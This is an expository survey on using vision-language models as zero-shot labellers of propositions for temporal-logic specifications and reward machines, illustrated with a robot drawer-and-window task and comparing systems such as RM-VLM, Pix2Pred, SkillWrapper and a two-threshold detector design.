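# Vision-language models as zero-shot detectors of task events for logical specifications

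## Logical task specifications and the labels they need

A logical task specification describes a task in a formal language, precisely enough that a program can decide from a record of an agent's behaviour whether the agent completed the task. Engineers write these specifications to verify controllers and to compute rewards in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. Every such language starts from basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the drawer is open", and checking a specification requires their truth values at each step. In a simulator, a few lines of code can supply these values. For robots with cameras, researchers have recently tried getting them from vision-language models (VLMs), pretrained models that take images and text and return a score, a detection or a written answer. They put each statement to the model as a question,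 often zero-shot, meaning without training on labelled examples from the environment at hand.

### One task, written in logic

Suppose a robot arm at a table has the instruction "open the drawer, then put the cube in it, and never open the window". The furniture is that of OGBench-Scene, a simulated manipulation environment that Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use as a test bed. Three atomic propositions, or propositions for short, are enough to express the task:

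- d: the drawer is open
- c: the cube is in the drawer
- w: the window is open

P denotes this set of three propositions. A label is the set of propositions that hold at one time step, so {d} means that the drawer is open, the cube is somewhere else and the window is shut. Three propositions give eight possible labels, and 2^P denotes the set of all of them. A labelling function L: S → 2^P maps each environment state in S to its label. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly wider definition in which the label may also depend on the previous state and the last action, because this makes it easier to refer to events such as movement.

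Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds statements about whole sequences of labels. Its original use was the specification of concurrent programs, which may run forever, but a robot's episode ends, so the version that matters here is LTL over finite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define it position by position, from position 0 to the last. A proposition is true at position i if the label there contains it, and "not" (¬) and "and" (∧) have their ordinary meaning. The temporal operators are these:

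- X φ ("next") is true at i if i is not the last position and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, no earlier than i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ: φ holds from now to the last position.

A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. The robot's instruction becomes

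F(d ∧ X F c) ∧ G ¬w

The formula is true if the drawer is open at some step, the cube is in it at a later step, and the window is never open. Without the X, a single label {d, c} would satisfy the first half, and nothing in the formula would correspond to the word "then". Even with the X, the formula is looser than the English because "put" is an action and c is a condition. An episode that began with the cube already in the drawer would satisfy the formula as soon as the robot opened the drawer and waited one step. The example therefore assumes that the cube starts on the table.

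Some familiar formulas also change meaning over finite sequences. G F φ requires φ to recur forever over an infinite run, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that over a finite run, G F φ and F G φ are both equivalent to φ holding at the last position. For a ten-minute episode, "always eventually at the charger" therefore requires only that the robot finish at the charger.

### The same task as a reward machine

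A formula separates sequences that satisfy it from those that do not. A learning agent needs a number at every step, and for this Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward machine, a finite automaton that takes labels as input and outputs reward. The fuller account by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, includes a "simple" form that suffices here. It consists of

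- a finite set U of machine states, one of which, u₀, is the initial state;
- a set T of terminal states, at which the episode ends;
- a transition function δ_u: U × 2^P → U ∪ T, which gives the next machine state for each current state and label;
- a reward function δ_r: U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward for that step.

In the general form, δ_r returns a reward function over environment transitions instead of a single number. The machine state records how far the task has progressed, while the environment state records where the arm, the cube and the furniture are.

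For the drawer task, two ordinary machine states and two terminal ones are enough.

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (drawer not yet opened) | w | rejected | 0 |
| u₀ | d ∧ ¬w | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | ¬d ∧ ¬w | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (drawer has been open) | w | rejected | 0 |
| u₁ | c ∧ ¬w | accepted | 1 |
| u₁ | ¬c ∧ ¬w | u₁ | 0 |

After every action, the labelling function labels the new state and the machine makes one transition. A successful episode might run as follows.

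| Step | In the scene | Label | Move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The arm reaches for the handle | ∅ | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | The drawer slides open | {d} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | The arm lifts the cube | {d} | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | The cube lands in the drawer | {d, c} | u₁ → accepted | 1 |

If the arm knocks the window open at step 3, the label is {d, w}, the machine moves to the rejecting state, and the episode ends without reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similarly structured task as their running example, in which an agent in a grid of offices must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on a decoration.

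The formula determines the table. One can read each machine state as the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied. At u₀ that is the whole formula. After a label that contains d and not w, F c ∧ G ¬w remains, and this is u₁. A label with w makes the remainder false, whatever follows. A label with c at u₁ leaves only G ¬w, which an episode that ends there satisfies. Ending the episode also ends the ban on opening the window, so a designer who wants the window shut afterwards must keep the machine running. Camacho and colleagues describe the general procedure, in which software compiles the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the satisfying sequences, and a second step attaches rewards. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though existing tools work well in practice.

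Reward machines can also do two things that LTL over finite sequences cannot. They can reward partial progress, for instance by giving 0.2 for opening the drawer, and they can express every regular property, including ones like "the sequence has even length" that no such LTL formula captures. Neither formalism can express properties that require unbounded counting.

### Why the machine state belongs in the agent's state

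Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The drawer task violates this assumption. When the cube drops into the open drawer with the window shut, the robot earns a reward of 1 if the window has been shut throughout, but nothing if the robot opened it earlier and closed it again. The scene and the action are the same in both cases, so no function of the two can assign the right reward. Camacho and colleagues give the household example of opening a freezer, taking something out and closing the door again, where the reward is due only after the whole sequence.

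Adding the machine state u to the environment state s restores the Markov property. Suppose the agent takes action a in the combined state (s, u). The environment draws a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The machine then moves to u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)) and outputs the reward δ_r(u, L(s′)). Since u′ and the reward are functions of only u and s′, the distribution of the next pair (s′, u′) and of the reward depends only on the present pair and the action. In the example of the cube dropping into the drawer, the two histories now give different combined states, one with machine state u₁ and the other with the rejecting state.

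Toro Icarte and colleagues state that any policy π(a | s, u) has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged process as in the original environment with the reward machine attached. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning therefore apply without modification, and the agent needs no record of the past beyond u.

The agent does need the labels, since it has to apply L at every step to know which machine state u it is in. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that a policy over (s, u) suffices if the agent can query the true labelling function. Replacing L with a learned approximation gives what the paper calls a surrogate problem. This is still a well-defined Markov decision process that an agent can learn to solve, but it encodes the task as the approximate labels define it. Nothing in the machine can reveal how that task differs from the one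 the true labels define.

### Where the labels come from

Given the labels, the machine's state and reward follow exactly by table lookup. The weak point is the labelling function, which the theory takes as given. Camacho and colleagues assume that one is available and leave the programmer to build it where necessary. This is easy in a simulator, which stores the drawer's position as a number, so the program can check whether "the drawer is open" by comparing that number with a threshold. According to Li, Klassen and colleagues, nearly all deep reinforcement learning methods based on formal languages rely on labelling functions hand-designed for the simulator.

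A real robot's camera supplies only pixels, so the robot must get its labels from a function of the images, and that function's output may be wrong. The gripper may hide the drawer's front, and a cube inside a closed drawer does not appear in the image. The same problem arises in driving. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) describes a self-driving car at a junction. The rules may be clear in temporal logic, but the car has to rely on noisy or obstructed sensors to determine the facts they refer to, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing, what colour the light is and what other drivers intend.

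Older methods either use a hand-written detector for each proposition or train a classifier on labelled examples. Hand-written detectors are specific to one camera and one scene, while classifiers need a lot of labelled data. Li, Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 labelled episodes per environment, which in their robotics domain came to 3.7 million interactions. Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, reduced the labelling work by labelling actions instead of conditions. If a video shows someone picking up a cup, the definition of the action implies that the hand was empty before and holds the cup after. They estimated that an expert could label 132,853 videos this way in about four working days, compared with 690 working days to produce the equivalent labels by hand. Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, in *Visual Reward Machines*, used no proposition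 labels and trained the labelling function from the rewards, given the automaton. This method can distinguish two propositions only if swapping them would change the task. In their Minecraft-like grid, the agent had to collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order, so the rewards did not show which was which. The task "open both the drawer and the window" has the same symmetry.

Trained classifiers can also be brittle. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier that a robotics team had tuned to recognise when a medium-sized gear was in place. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on successes and on failures, fell from 98.4% with the camera used in training to 53.1% with a camera on the other side of the basket. Guessing gives 50%. A pretrained VLM fine-tuned on the same task fell only from 94.4% to 89.8%. Both models had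 been trained on labelled examples of the task, so the comparison supports broad pretraining but is only weak evidence about zero-shot use.

### The kinds of pretrained model

Four kinds of model appear in this work, and they differ in what they return. An image-text similarity model such as CLIP takes an image and one or more texts and scores how well each text fits the image. It is trained contrastively, to give higher scores to images and captions that belong together and lower scores to those that don't. For the drawer, one could score "the drawer is open" against "the drawer is closed". Someone still has to decide which scores count as true.

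Open-vocabulary object detectors take a phrase and return the image regions that match it, each with a confidence score. Earlier detectors recognised only a fixed list of object classes, so they are poorly suited to specifications whose vocabulary changes with the task. Detection suits propositions about presence, such as "there is a cube on the table". A relation such as "the cube is in the drawer" has to be expressed in the phrase itself or in a rule about how the detected regions overlap.

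Generative VLMs take images and a question and write an answer. Flamingo, which Du and colleagues used, connects a vision encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 are more recent generative VLMs. These models can take propositions, including relations, in nearly the words a person would use, and many accept several frames at once. Du and colleagues gave Flamingo eight-frame clips with questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

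Text-only language models can label propositions when the observation is already text, as in a text-based game, or when another component has described the scene in words. Some of these systems also use a language model to write the specification. In RM-VLM, a language model generates the propositions and the reward machine from an English task description, and a VLM then labels the images.

Parac and Ardon use the machine state to track the history and a VLM to evaluate individual images. They give two reasons for not dropping the logic and simply asking a video model whether the robot opened the drawer, put the cube in it and left the window alone. First, the meaning of an image depends on what came before it, which a single frame does not show. Second, when a VLM gets the whole sequence, its estimates can drift with position, so that a frame scores higher merely because it comes late.

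This line of work is short. In 2023 Du and colleagues treated success detection as answering questions about a whole task, and found that Flamingo could not do it without fine-tuning. On first-person videos of everyday activities, it scored 50%, or 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. (They use "zero-shot" both for this model without fine-tuning and for fine-tuned models tested under conditions absent from the training data.) *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) moved from whole tasks to single propositions, using an open-vocabulary detector to evaluate the conditions in an automaton that directly controls a robot. The same year, Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a zero-shot labeller on images of a simple driving game and found it nearly as effective as a network trained on true labels. In 2026 Parac and Ardon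 trained policies from images using a VLM's labels, without fine-tuning the VLM.

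## Turning propositions into questions for a model

Someone has to choose the propositions before a labelling function can check them. In the drawer example, a person could take them directly from the instruction. Each new task needs a new list of propositions and a new reward machine, and each proposition must be worded as a question that a model can answer from an image. Language models can now write the list and the machine fairly reliably, at least in small simulated worlds. The questions need more careful wording than they usually get, because a VLM labels what the question describes, even if whoever wrote the formula meant something else.

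### Where the propositions come from

Parac and Ardon start from English commands. Their manipulation environment has four: open both the drawer and the window; close both and re-engage their locks; place the cube into the drawer; place the cube into the drawer and open the window. A language model (the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4) receives all four commands with a description of the scene and writes one set of propositions for all of them. It then writes a reward machine for each command using that set. Because the tasks share propositions, one round of image labelling can serve all four.

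In the first step, the model is instructed to write only propositions that describe an event or condition the commands mention directly. It may not add preconditions, counts, or pairs of propositions that negate each other. The expert-written list for this environment has five propositions: the drawer is unlocked, the window is unlocked, the drawer is open, the window is fully open, and the cube is inside the drawer. The command to open the drawer and the window does not mention locks, although a locked drawer will not open. The lock propositions qualify under these rules only because a different command mentions them, so a shared list can give a task propositions that its own command would not have produced.

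The model's list needs careful checking because two lists can carry the same information in different forms. In GeoGrid, a grid world with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours, the experts used three colour propositions and two shape propositions, while the model wrote one proposition for each of the six objects. The experts' "on a red object" is equivalent to the model's "on the red circle" or "on the red triangle". Parac and Ardon therefore had the language model rewrite each generated proposition as a Boolean formula over the expert ones. In every run, the generated propositions could express all the expert propositions that the tasks required, and 172 of the 173 generated propositions appeared in at least one of the machines written later. This check is limited because the same model wrote the propositions and translated them.

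Each machine was tested for equivalence with an expert's machine, meaning that both have the same minimal accepting label sequences up to length 15. The tests covered twelve tasks in three environments, with ten runs per task.

| Propositions supplied | What the model had to write | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | One machine per independent sub-task | 120 of 120 |
| Generated by the model | One machine per independent sub-task | 114 of 120 |
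| Expert-written | A single machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |

The six failures in the second row were malformed machines, such as non-deterministic ones. If one transition requires "red" and another requires "triangle", both apply to a red triangle, and the next state is undefined if they lead to different states. These faults are fairly benign because a program can find them by checking the possible labels before training starts.

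The single-machine prompt failed in every run on three of the four manipulation tasks, which account for 30 of the 33 failures in the last row. These three tasks can be done in more than one order. To open both the drawer and the window, for example, the robot can start with either, and each goes from locked to unlocked to open. If the model writes a separate three-state machine for each, software pairs their states into nine combinations, so the model doesn't have to write them out. A single machine has to cover all nine, along with the transitions back when a lock re-engages or a panel slides shut. Both prompts succeeded in all ten runs of "place the cube into the drawer".

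These are good results, but the prompt helped the model a lot. It includes physical constraints that a person wrote for each environment, such as that the cube stays in the drawer if the drawer later closes. For an environment in which the agent picks up coloured objects, the constraints even include advice to add a rejecting transition for every pickup except the next expected one if the task prescribes a strict order. The prompt also has the model assume that no sub-goal already holds at the start, as the drawer formula needed to assume about the cube. Parac and Ardon trained their policies on the expert-written propositions and machines, so the figures in the table measure only the generation step.

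Other systems derive propositions from images of a robot at work. In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) present Pix2Pred, which learns what a robot's skills do so that a planner can combine them. A VLM receives the images and actions of a demonstration and proposes statements that might matter, with synonyms and antonyms for each. This sometimes produced over 1,000 candidates, so the researchers capped the number at 25 per demonstration in their two real-robot domains. An optimisation step then keeps a compact subset that makes planning efficient. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained model to propose a new statement only when the existing ones cannot explain the data. For example, if a robot stacks an object successfully once and fails once, but the learned model predicts success both times, the pretrained model receives both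 cases and proposes a statement that tells them apart.

Both methods look for propositions that predict what actions will do, whereas a specification needs the ones that a person's request refers to. These can differ, but a missing proposition causes similar problems in either case. Yang and colleagues compared SkillWrapper with a version restricted to eight fixed propositions, none of which expressed that an object has nothing on top of it. With the restricted version, the planner often produced plans that pulled an object out from the bottom of a stack. A specification written with the same eight propositions could not forbid this.

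A proposition can also fit the task description but be impossible to check from the available images. Athalye and colleagues discarded every proposed proposition about the hand of their robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, because the hand is out of view of all its cameras. The generation prompt in RM-VLM has no comparable rule. The language model works from text, so it can write a proposition that cannot be checked from any frame, although Parac and Ardon report that the method works best when propositions correspond to visually unambiguous states.

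### From a proposition to a query

The simplest way to turn a proposition into a question is a template. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for planning from images, with propositions taken from PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. A PDDL predicate is a statement with open slots, such as "the agent is holding x", and filling the slots with objects gives a proposition. A fixed sentence pattern for each predicate turns "(holding bowl)" into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the VLM answers yes or no from the current image. A person writes one pattern per predicate, however many objects there are. Pix2Pred uses no template and gives the VLM the formal expression itself, for instance "cooked(patty1)".

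A designer must also choose which propositions to ask about at a given moment. S3E, a 2025 system by Azran and colleagues, asks about all of them. As Merler and colleagues describe it, S3E combines every predicate with every possible object, has a language model phrase the results as questions, and puts every question to a VLM at each step of the plan. Merler and colleagues consider the method unscalable because the number of questions grows quickly. With ten small objects and five pieces of furniture, "x is in y" alone gives 50 questions, and "x is next to y" gives 210 if the order of the pair matters.

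DKPROMPT, by Zhang and colleagues, queries the VLM only about the current action. For example, before a robot opens a drawer, the VLM checks the action's preconditions, such as that the drawer is closed and the hand is free. Afterwards, it checks the effect, that the drawer is open. If an answer differs from what the planner expects, the system updates its description of the scene and plans again. Merler and colleagues use a similar procedure, but also do a full enumeration at the start and after any mismatch.

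Zhang and colleagues reported that DKPROMPT did much better than a VLM that chooses actions directly, but Merler and colleagues point out that only DKPROMPT could replan during the task. When Merler and colleagues let both approaches replan, the one that asks about propositions solved 46% of tasks in a world of coloured blocks, and the one that chooses actions directly solved 9%. In a simulated household, they solved 5% and 34% respectively.

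Checking only an action's preconditions and effects can also miss violations of a logical specification. Suppose the robot is putting the cube in the drawer and its elbow pushes the window open. The window is neither a precondition nor an effect of the action, so no question about it comes up unless some other answer happens to be wrong. "Never open the window" would then go unchecked at the step where the robot violates it. The state of the reward machine gives a better shortlist of questions. In the machine for the drawer task, the transitions out of u₀ depend on d and w, and those out of u₁ depend on c and w. The question about the window therefore stays on the list throughout, as it must because the ban applies at every step.

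A query also has to make clear which object it is about. "Is the cup full?" has no definite answer when two cups are in view. Merler and colleagues draw labelled boxes around identical objects, so a question can refer to "book_1" or "book_2". Athalye and colleagues write names next to the objects in their simulated scenes, which they call critical for the VLM to identify what the text refers to. With the real robot, they found that short descriptions such as "blue mop" were enough. Drawing labels on the image requires an object detector that can tell similar objects apart and follow each one from frame to frame.

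#### Adding the previous image and its labels

Pix2Pred gives the VLM more context than the other systems do. For the first image of a task, the prompt contains only the image and the list of propositions. For later images, it also contains the previous image, the action the robot has just taken, and the VLM's previous answer. The VLM first writes which changes it expects from the action, then which changes it can see, and finally a value for each proposition with an explanation. All propositions go into a single query. Athalye and colleagues think a separate query for each proposition would probably give more accurate labels but would be much slower.

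The extra context helps, for example, when an object is hidden. A patty that was cooked a moment ago is still cooked, even if the bun now covers it. But the same context lets an early mistake persist, since the VLM can copy the old value and cite it as the reason. Athalye and colleagues saw this happen and added a follow-up message that repeats the previous values, warns that some may have misled the model, and asks it to check its answer. They use this message only when collecting training data.

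The VLM may also report what the action should have achieved without checking closely whether it did. A test by Merler and colleagues shows how much a model can do from text alone in a familiar setting. When they gave blank images to a VLM that plans household tasks directly, it still solved 24% of the tasks, as many as with the real images. In the blocks world, its success rate fell from 16% to 4%. The test concerned the choice of actions, but anyone who includes the last action in a labelling prompt could run the same comparison on the labels.

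The VLM in Pix2Pred may answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system treats "unknown" as false. This follows a convention from planning, where a state lists the true propositions and any proposition not listed is false. The convention can produce odd combinations, as in an example from Athalye and colleagues where the model answers "unknown" for both "busy(robot)" and "free(robot)", so the system records the robot as neither busy nor free.

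In a temporal formula, the convention also makes goals harder to satisfy and bans easier. If the camera cannot see the drawer, "the drawer is open" becomes false, and a task that requires an open drawer waits. If the camera cannot see the window, "the window is open" also becomes false, and the ban on opening it counts as respected. For a safety condition, it would make more sense to treat the unseen proposition as true, or to require a different one, such as "the window is visibly shut", to hold at every step.

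### The wording as part of the specification

Each part of the labelling prompt in RM-VLM specifies something that the formula leaves open. The prompt starts with a description of the scene, which is the same for all propositions. In the manipulation environment, this description gives the locations of the drawer, the window and the two lock buttons, specifies that red means locked, and describes what the drawer and window look like when open and when closed. The prompt then gives one proposition, phrased as a question, and two reference frames, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false. It ends with the numbered frames of an episode in their original order. For each of these frames, the VLM writes a short analysis of the visual evidence and then a 1 or a 0.

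The reference frames are labelled examples from the environment. The method is zero-shot in the usual sense because it involves no training, but someone has to find a positive and a negative frame for each proposition, or ten frames for the five propositions here. The frames also have some influence on what a proposition means. If the positive example for "the drawer is open" shows a fully open drawer, a drawer open by two centimetres looks more like the negative example.

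Parac and Ardon give concern about position drift as one reason for using a reward machine, yet the labelling prompt still shows the episode as an ordered sequence of frames. The question is simpler than "how far has the task progressed?", but the VLM could still use a frame's position to answer it.

A cube in a closed drawer is invisible, so the scene description states that if the cube is not visible, it is inside the drawer. This rule is sensible in the simulator because the cube has nowhere else to go and Parac and Ardon render the robot arm as transparent, so it hides very little. On a real table, the same rule would label the cube as inside the drawer every time the gripper passed in front of it, and a single such label at u₁ is enough to complete the task and trigger the reward.

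The question about the window specifies that "A partially open window does not count", so only a window whose handle has reached the bottom qualifies. This clause is a decision about what the task requires, not a hint to help the VLM with a difficult image. Whether a half-open window should count depends on the instruction someone gives.

| What the question counts as "open" | "Open the window" | "Never open the window" | "Close the window" |
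|---|---|---|---|
| Only a fully open window | Not done yet | Not violated | Done |
| Any visible gap | Done | Violated | Not done yet |

RM-VLM uses the reading in the first row. Parac and Ardon presumably chose it because it is the stricter reading for a robot that has to open the window. It would be far too lax for the ban in the drawer example, since the robot could leave the window nine-tenths open. It also affects one of their own tasks, "close the open drawer and window", which needs a proposition for a closed window. The list contains only "the window is fully open", so a machine can express closing only as the negation of that. Under the question's wording, a window moved slightly back from fully open already counts as closed.

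The formula G ¬w is identical in both rows of the table, and so is the automaton that software compiles from it. Verifying the automaton, or proving that a policy satisfies it, therefore establishes a statement about w, whose meaning depends on the question. The questions therefore belong in the specification and should go through the same review as the formula. One simple safeguard is to use two propositions where a condition has a middle ground, such as "the window is fully open" and "the window is fully shut". A half-open window makes both false, so they are not negations of each other, and even the generation rules in RM-VLM permit the pair. Goals can then use whichever proposition they need, and the ban becomes "always fully shut".

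Some propositions describe something that a single frame cannot show. In the pickup environment, the propositions are events, so the VLM has to identify the frame at which an object disappears. In GeoGrid, the prompt only needs to explain that the agent is "on" an object when the orange square marking the agent is in the same cell as the object.

### How much the phrasing matters

Researchers who build these systems tend to agree that the prompt matters a lot. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes prompt-based methods as sensitive to prompt design and brittle in cluttered scenes, and gives this as a reason to avoid prompting at the labelling stage. In its system, a language model only proposes how each action should change a proposition, and those proposals supervise a small classifier trained on demonstrations. The system's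 success rate was two to four times that of methods that rely on prompting. Because the comparison is between complete systems, it does not separate the effect of a badly worded question from that of a model that cannot see the answer.

There is less evidence that isolates the effect of a particular prompt feature, and most of it concerns neighbouring problems. The clearest result is that splitting a task into sub-tasks raised the number of correct reward machines from 87 to 120. Parac and Ardon ran a small test in GeoGrid that compared asking jointly with asking separately. They had the VLM estimate an agent's progress towards "reach a red object or a triangle", either with that single question or with one question for each half, taking the higher of the two estimates. They then measured how well the estimates ranked the frames of optimal episodes in time, with 1 as a perfect score. The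 joint question scored 0.931 and the separate questions 0.944, each with a standard error of 0.010. Splitting the question did not lower the score, and the gain is within the noise. Because the test measured progress estimates in a very simple scene, it is weak evidence about Pix2Pred's choice to ask about many unrelated propositions at once.

When a precondition check failed or an action turned out to be impossible, Merler and colleagues added a record of the incident, including the questions and the VLM's answers, to the next prompts. With the record, the average success rate across the two domains went from 25% to 26%. Athalye and colleagues found step-by-step reasoning extremely useful for labelling, while Merler and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from it.

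Parac and Ardon did not test the two main features of RM-VLM's labelling prompt in this way. They used one wording for each proposition and always supplied the reference frames, so their label accuracies do not show what either feature contributes. The window label was the least accurate of the five, so the clause about partially open windows did not make that question easy.

#### Paraphrase

SkillWrapper compares two sets of definitions for the same scenes, one written by a planning expert and one by a pretrained model.

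| Subject | Expert's definition | Model's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | It is clean after wiping | Its upper surface has visible food traces |
| Mug | It has something inside | Its contents reach the inner rim or higher |
| Burger patty | It is cooked and ready to eat or use | It has a browned surface or grill marks and is not pink |

The expert's definitions mention a plate's history and a patty's purpose, while the model's mostly describe what is visible in an image. In experiments with real robots, the system with the model's propositions outperformed the one with the expert's, and Yang and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may be better at interpreting definitions they wrote themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two systems also used different descriptions of the robot's actions and the definitions differ in meaning.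 A half-full mug, for example, satisfies the expert's definition but not the model's. In the simulated kitchen, the expert's version performed better.

The style of SkillWrapper's generated definitions does seem safe to borrow. "The cube is in the drawer" doesn't specify whether a cube balanced on the drawer's edge counts. One of SkillWrapper's definitions handles the same problem for a knife in a container by requiring that part of the knife lie below the rim and that the walls enclose it on the sides. A person can check that definition against a photograph as easily as a VLM can.

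Pix2Pred handles paraphrase by trying several wordings. The VLM proposes synonyms, so the system labels the same images of lettuce for "chopped", "cut" and "sliced", along with "whole", "intact" and "uncut". Athalye and colleagues single out "chopped" and "cut" as both relevant to the goal and accurately labelled in one demonstration, and the optimisation step chose "chopped". This one example suggests that a VLM can label some near-synonyms more accurately than others. A planner can use whichever word works best, but someone writing a specification has less freedom, because a word that is easier to label may describe a slightly different condition from the one the user cares about.

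Sometimes rewording a proposition does not help. In a task with a juicer, the VLM could not reliably tell whether a cup stood below the correct valve. Athalye and colleagues tried several names for the proposition, including "UnderWasteValve", "ReadyToReceiveWaste" and "WithinWasteRegion", but none worked. They then marked and labelled the two regions on the table itself, and found this necessary both for learning and for labelling at test time. When a label stays unreliable after several rewordings, changing the scene or the camera may help more.

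#### Negation

A logical specification can avoid negated questions, a familiar problem in natural language. Because the formula already contains the symbol ¬, the VLM has to answer only "Is the drawer open?", and the machine inverts the label where necessary. RM-VLM achieves this by prohibiting propositions that negate each other. This rule guarantees that "open" and "not open" never hold together, which two separate questions could not guarantee.

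If "closed" is computed as the negation of "open", the machine registers a closed drawer in every frame where the VLM misses an open one. A question that rarely produces false reports of "open" but misses some open drawers will therefore produce false reports of "closed", and a specification that uses both propositions is exposed to both kinds of error. The alternative is to ask the VLM about the negation directly. RM-VLM does this in one case, when it estimates how close the robot is to making a proposition false in the manipulation environment.

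Asking a VLM about both a condition and its opposite can expose confusion over the wording, but not a misreading of the image. In SkillWrapper's experiments with a Franka robot arm, the list of propositions included both "the gripper is empty" and "the gripper is holding the object". These two caused all the planning failures, and they went wrong almost simultaneously. Yang and colleagues traced the errors to a sponge whose colour may have been too close to the background. If the VLM cannot see the sponge, it will answer that the gripper is empty and that it is not holding the object, so the two answers will be consistent.

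### Propositions about text

The same queries can be used on text, such as a message from a text-based game or an entry in a server log. The text replaces the frame, and the definition, examples and yes-no question can stay the same. The problem is then missing information in the text rather than occlusion. If a log records every change to the drawer, the model can infer that the drawer hasn't changed when the log doesn't mention it. It can't infer this from a room description that lists only noteworthy things. The prompt therefore has to specify which kind of text it is, just as RM-VLM's scene description specifies where an invisible cube must be.

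RM-VLM includes a text-only version of the question. For each machine state, the language model must determine whether a given proposition is true when the machine arrives there and whether a single action could change it at the next step. It is given the scene description, the physical constraints and the machine, but no image. Its answers matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, and the one failure was a response in the wrong format. The model was inferring what must hold at a given stage of a task from a short, carefully written description. Extracting the same facts from a long log not written for that purpose is harder, and the 119 successes don't show how often a model would do it correctly.

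## From the model's output to a truth value

A reward machine needs a true or false value for each proposition, so a rule has to convert the model's score, confidence or written answer into a label. If the proposition is "the drawer is open", a lenient rule labels some closed drawers as open, and a strict one misses some open drawers. A rule can also leave difficult cases undecided, and several systems from 2025 and 2026 pass that uncertainty to a planner.

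### Four ways to read the output

A similarity score from a model such as CLIP has no natural cutoff between true and false, because it depends on the wording of the text as well as on whether the text is true of the image. Comparing the scores for "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed" requires no threshold or labelled data, but it forces a choice even if the drawer is outside the frame. A fixed threshold on a single score avoids the forced choice, but setting it requires labelled images, and the value that works for the drawer may not work for a window.

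An open-vocabulary detector's confidence is zero if it finds no match for the phrase. This zero is ambiguous. If the phrase describes a cube, for example, the cube may be absent or the robot's gripper may be covering it. A detector can also get an object's attributes wrong, such as the colour of a traffic light, even when it finds the object easily.

Using the written answer requires the least access to the model, because any generative VLM with a text interface will work. A program looks for "yes" or "no" in the reply, with some fallback for malformed replies. However, a narrow "yes" looks the same as a confident one, so a designer who wants fewer false alarms can adjust only the prompt.

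Before it writes a word, a generative VLM computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). From the probabilities of the two answers one can compute

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The score p is P(yes) divided by the sum of P(yes) and P(no), so if P(yes) is 0.6 and P(no) is 0.2, p is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 usually reproduces the model's written answer, but other cut-offs are possible. Computing p requires access to the output distribution, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. The score also doesn't show how much probability went to other tokens. If P(yes) is 0.003 and P(no) is 0.001, p is still 0.75, although the model would almost certainly have written something else. When the prompt asks for an analysis before the answer, as in RM-VLM, p mostly reflects whether "yes" follows from that analysis, so it tends to be close to 0 or 1 even if the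 model misread the image.

### Two thresholds and a guarantee

An early design by Yang, Neary and Topcu applies two thresholds to a detector's confidence score. GPT-4 writes the steps of a task and the preconditions and effects of each action, and a program converts them into an automaton that controls the robot. A detector called Grounded-SAM evaluates the automaton's propositions on camera images. A score above 0.45 makes a proposition true, a score below 0.2 makes it false, and anything in between makes it "uncertain". Each state of the automaton has an extra transition back to itself for uncertain labels, during which the controller takes no action.

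In their road-crossing example, the detector classified a red light as green with a confidence of 0.4. With a single threshold of 0.3, the controller would have crossed, but with two thresholds it waited.

The design comes with a guarantee. Yang and colleagues ran the detector on Argoverse, a dataset of driving scenes, and compared its results for objects such as crosswalks, traffic lights and cars with the true labels. At the chosen thresholds, 98.3% of the "true" labels and 97.5% of the "false" labels were correct. Separately, a model checker (a program that examines all possible runs of an automaton) proved that the controller never crosses without a green light, provided that every label other than "uncertain" is correct. The probability of satisfying the specification is then at least the probability that all N of those labels are correct, which they put at

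min(0.983, 0.975)^N = 0.975^N

The road example has five such evaluations, so the bound is 0.88. For 100 evaluations it is 0.08. N counts evaluations, not time steps, so a controller that checks two propositions every second reaches 100 in 50 seconds. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every wrong label as a violation, even though mistaking a green light for a red one only delays the crossing.

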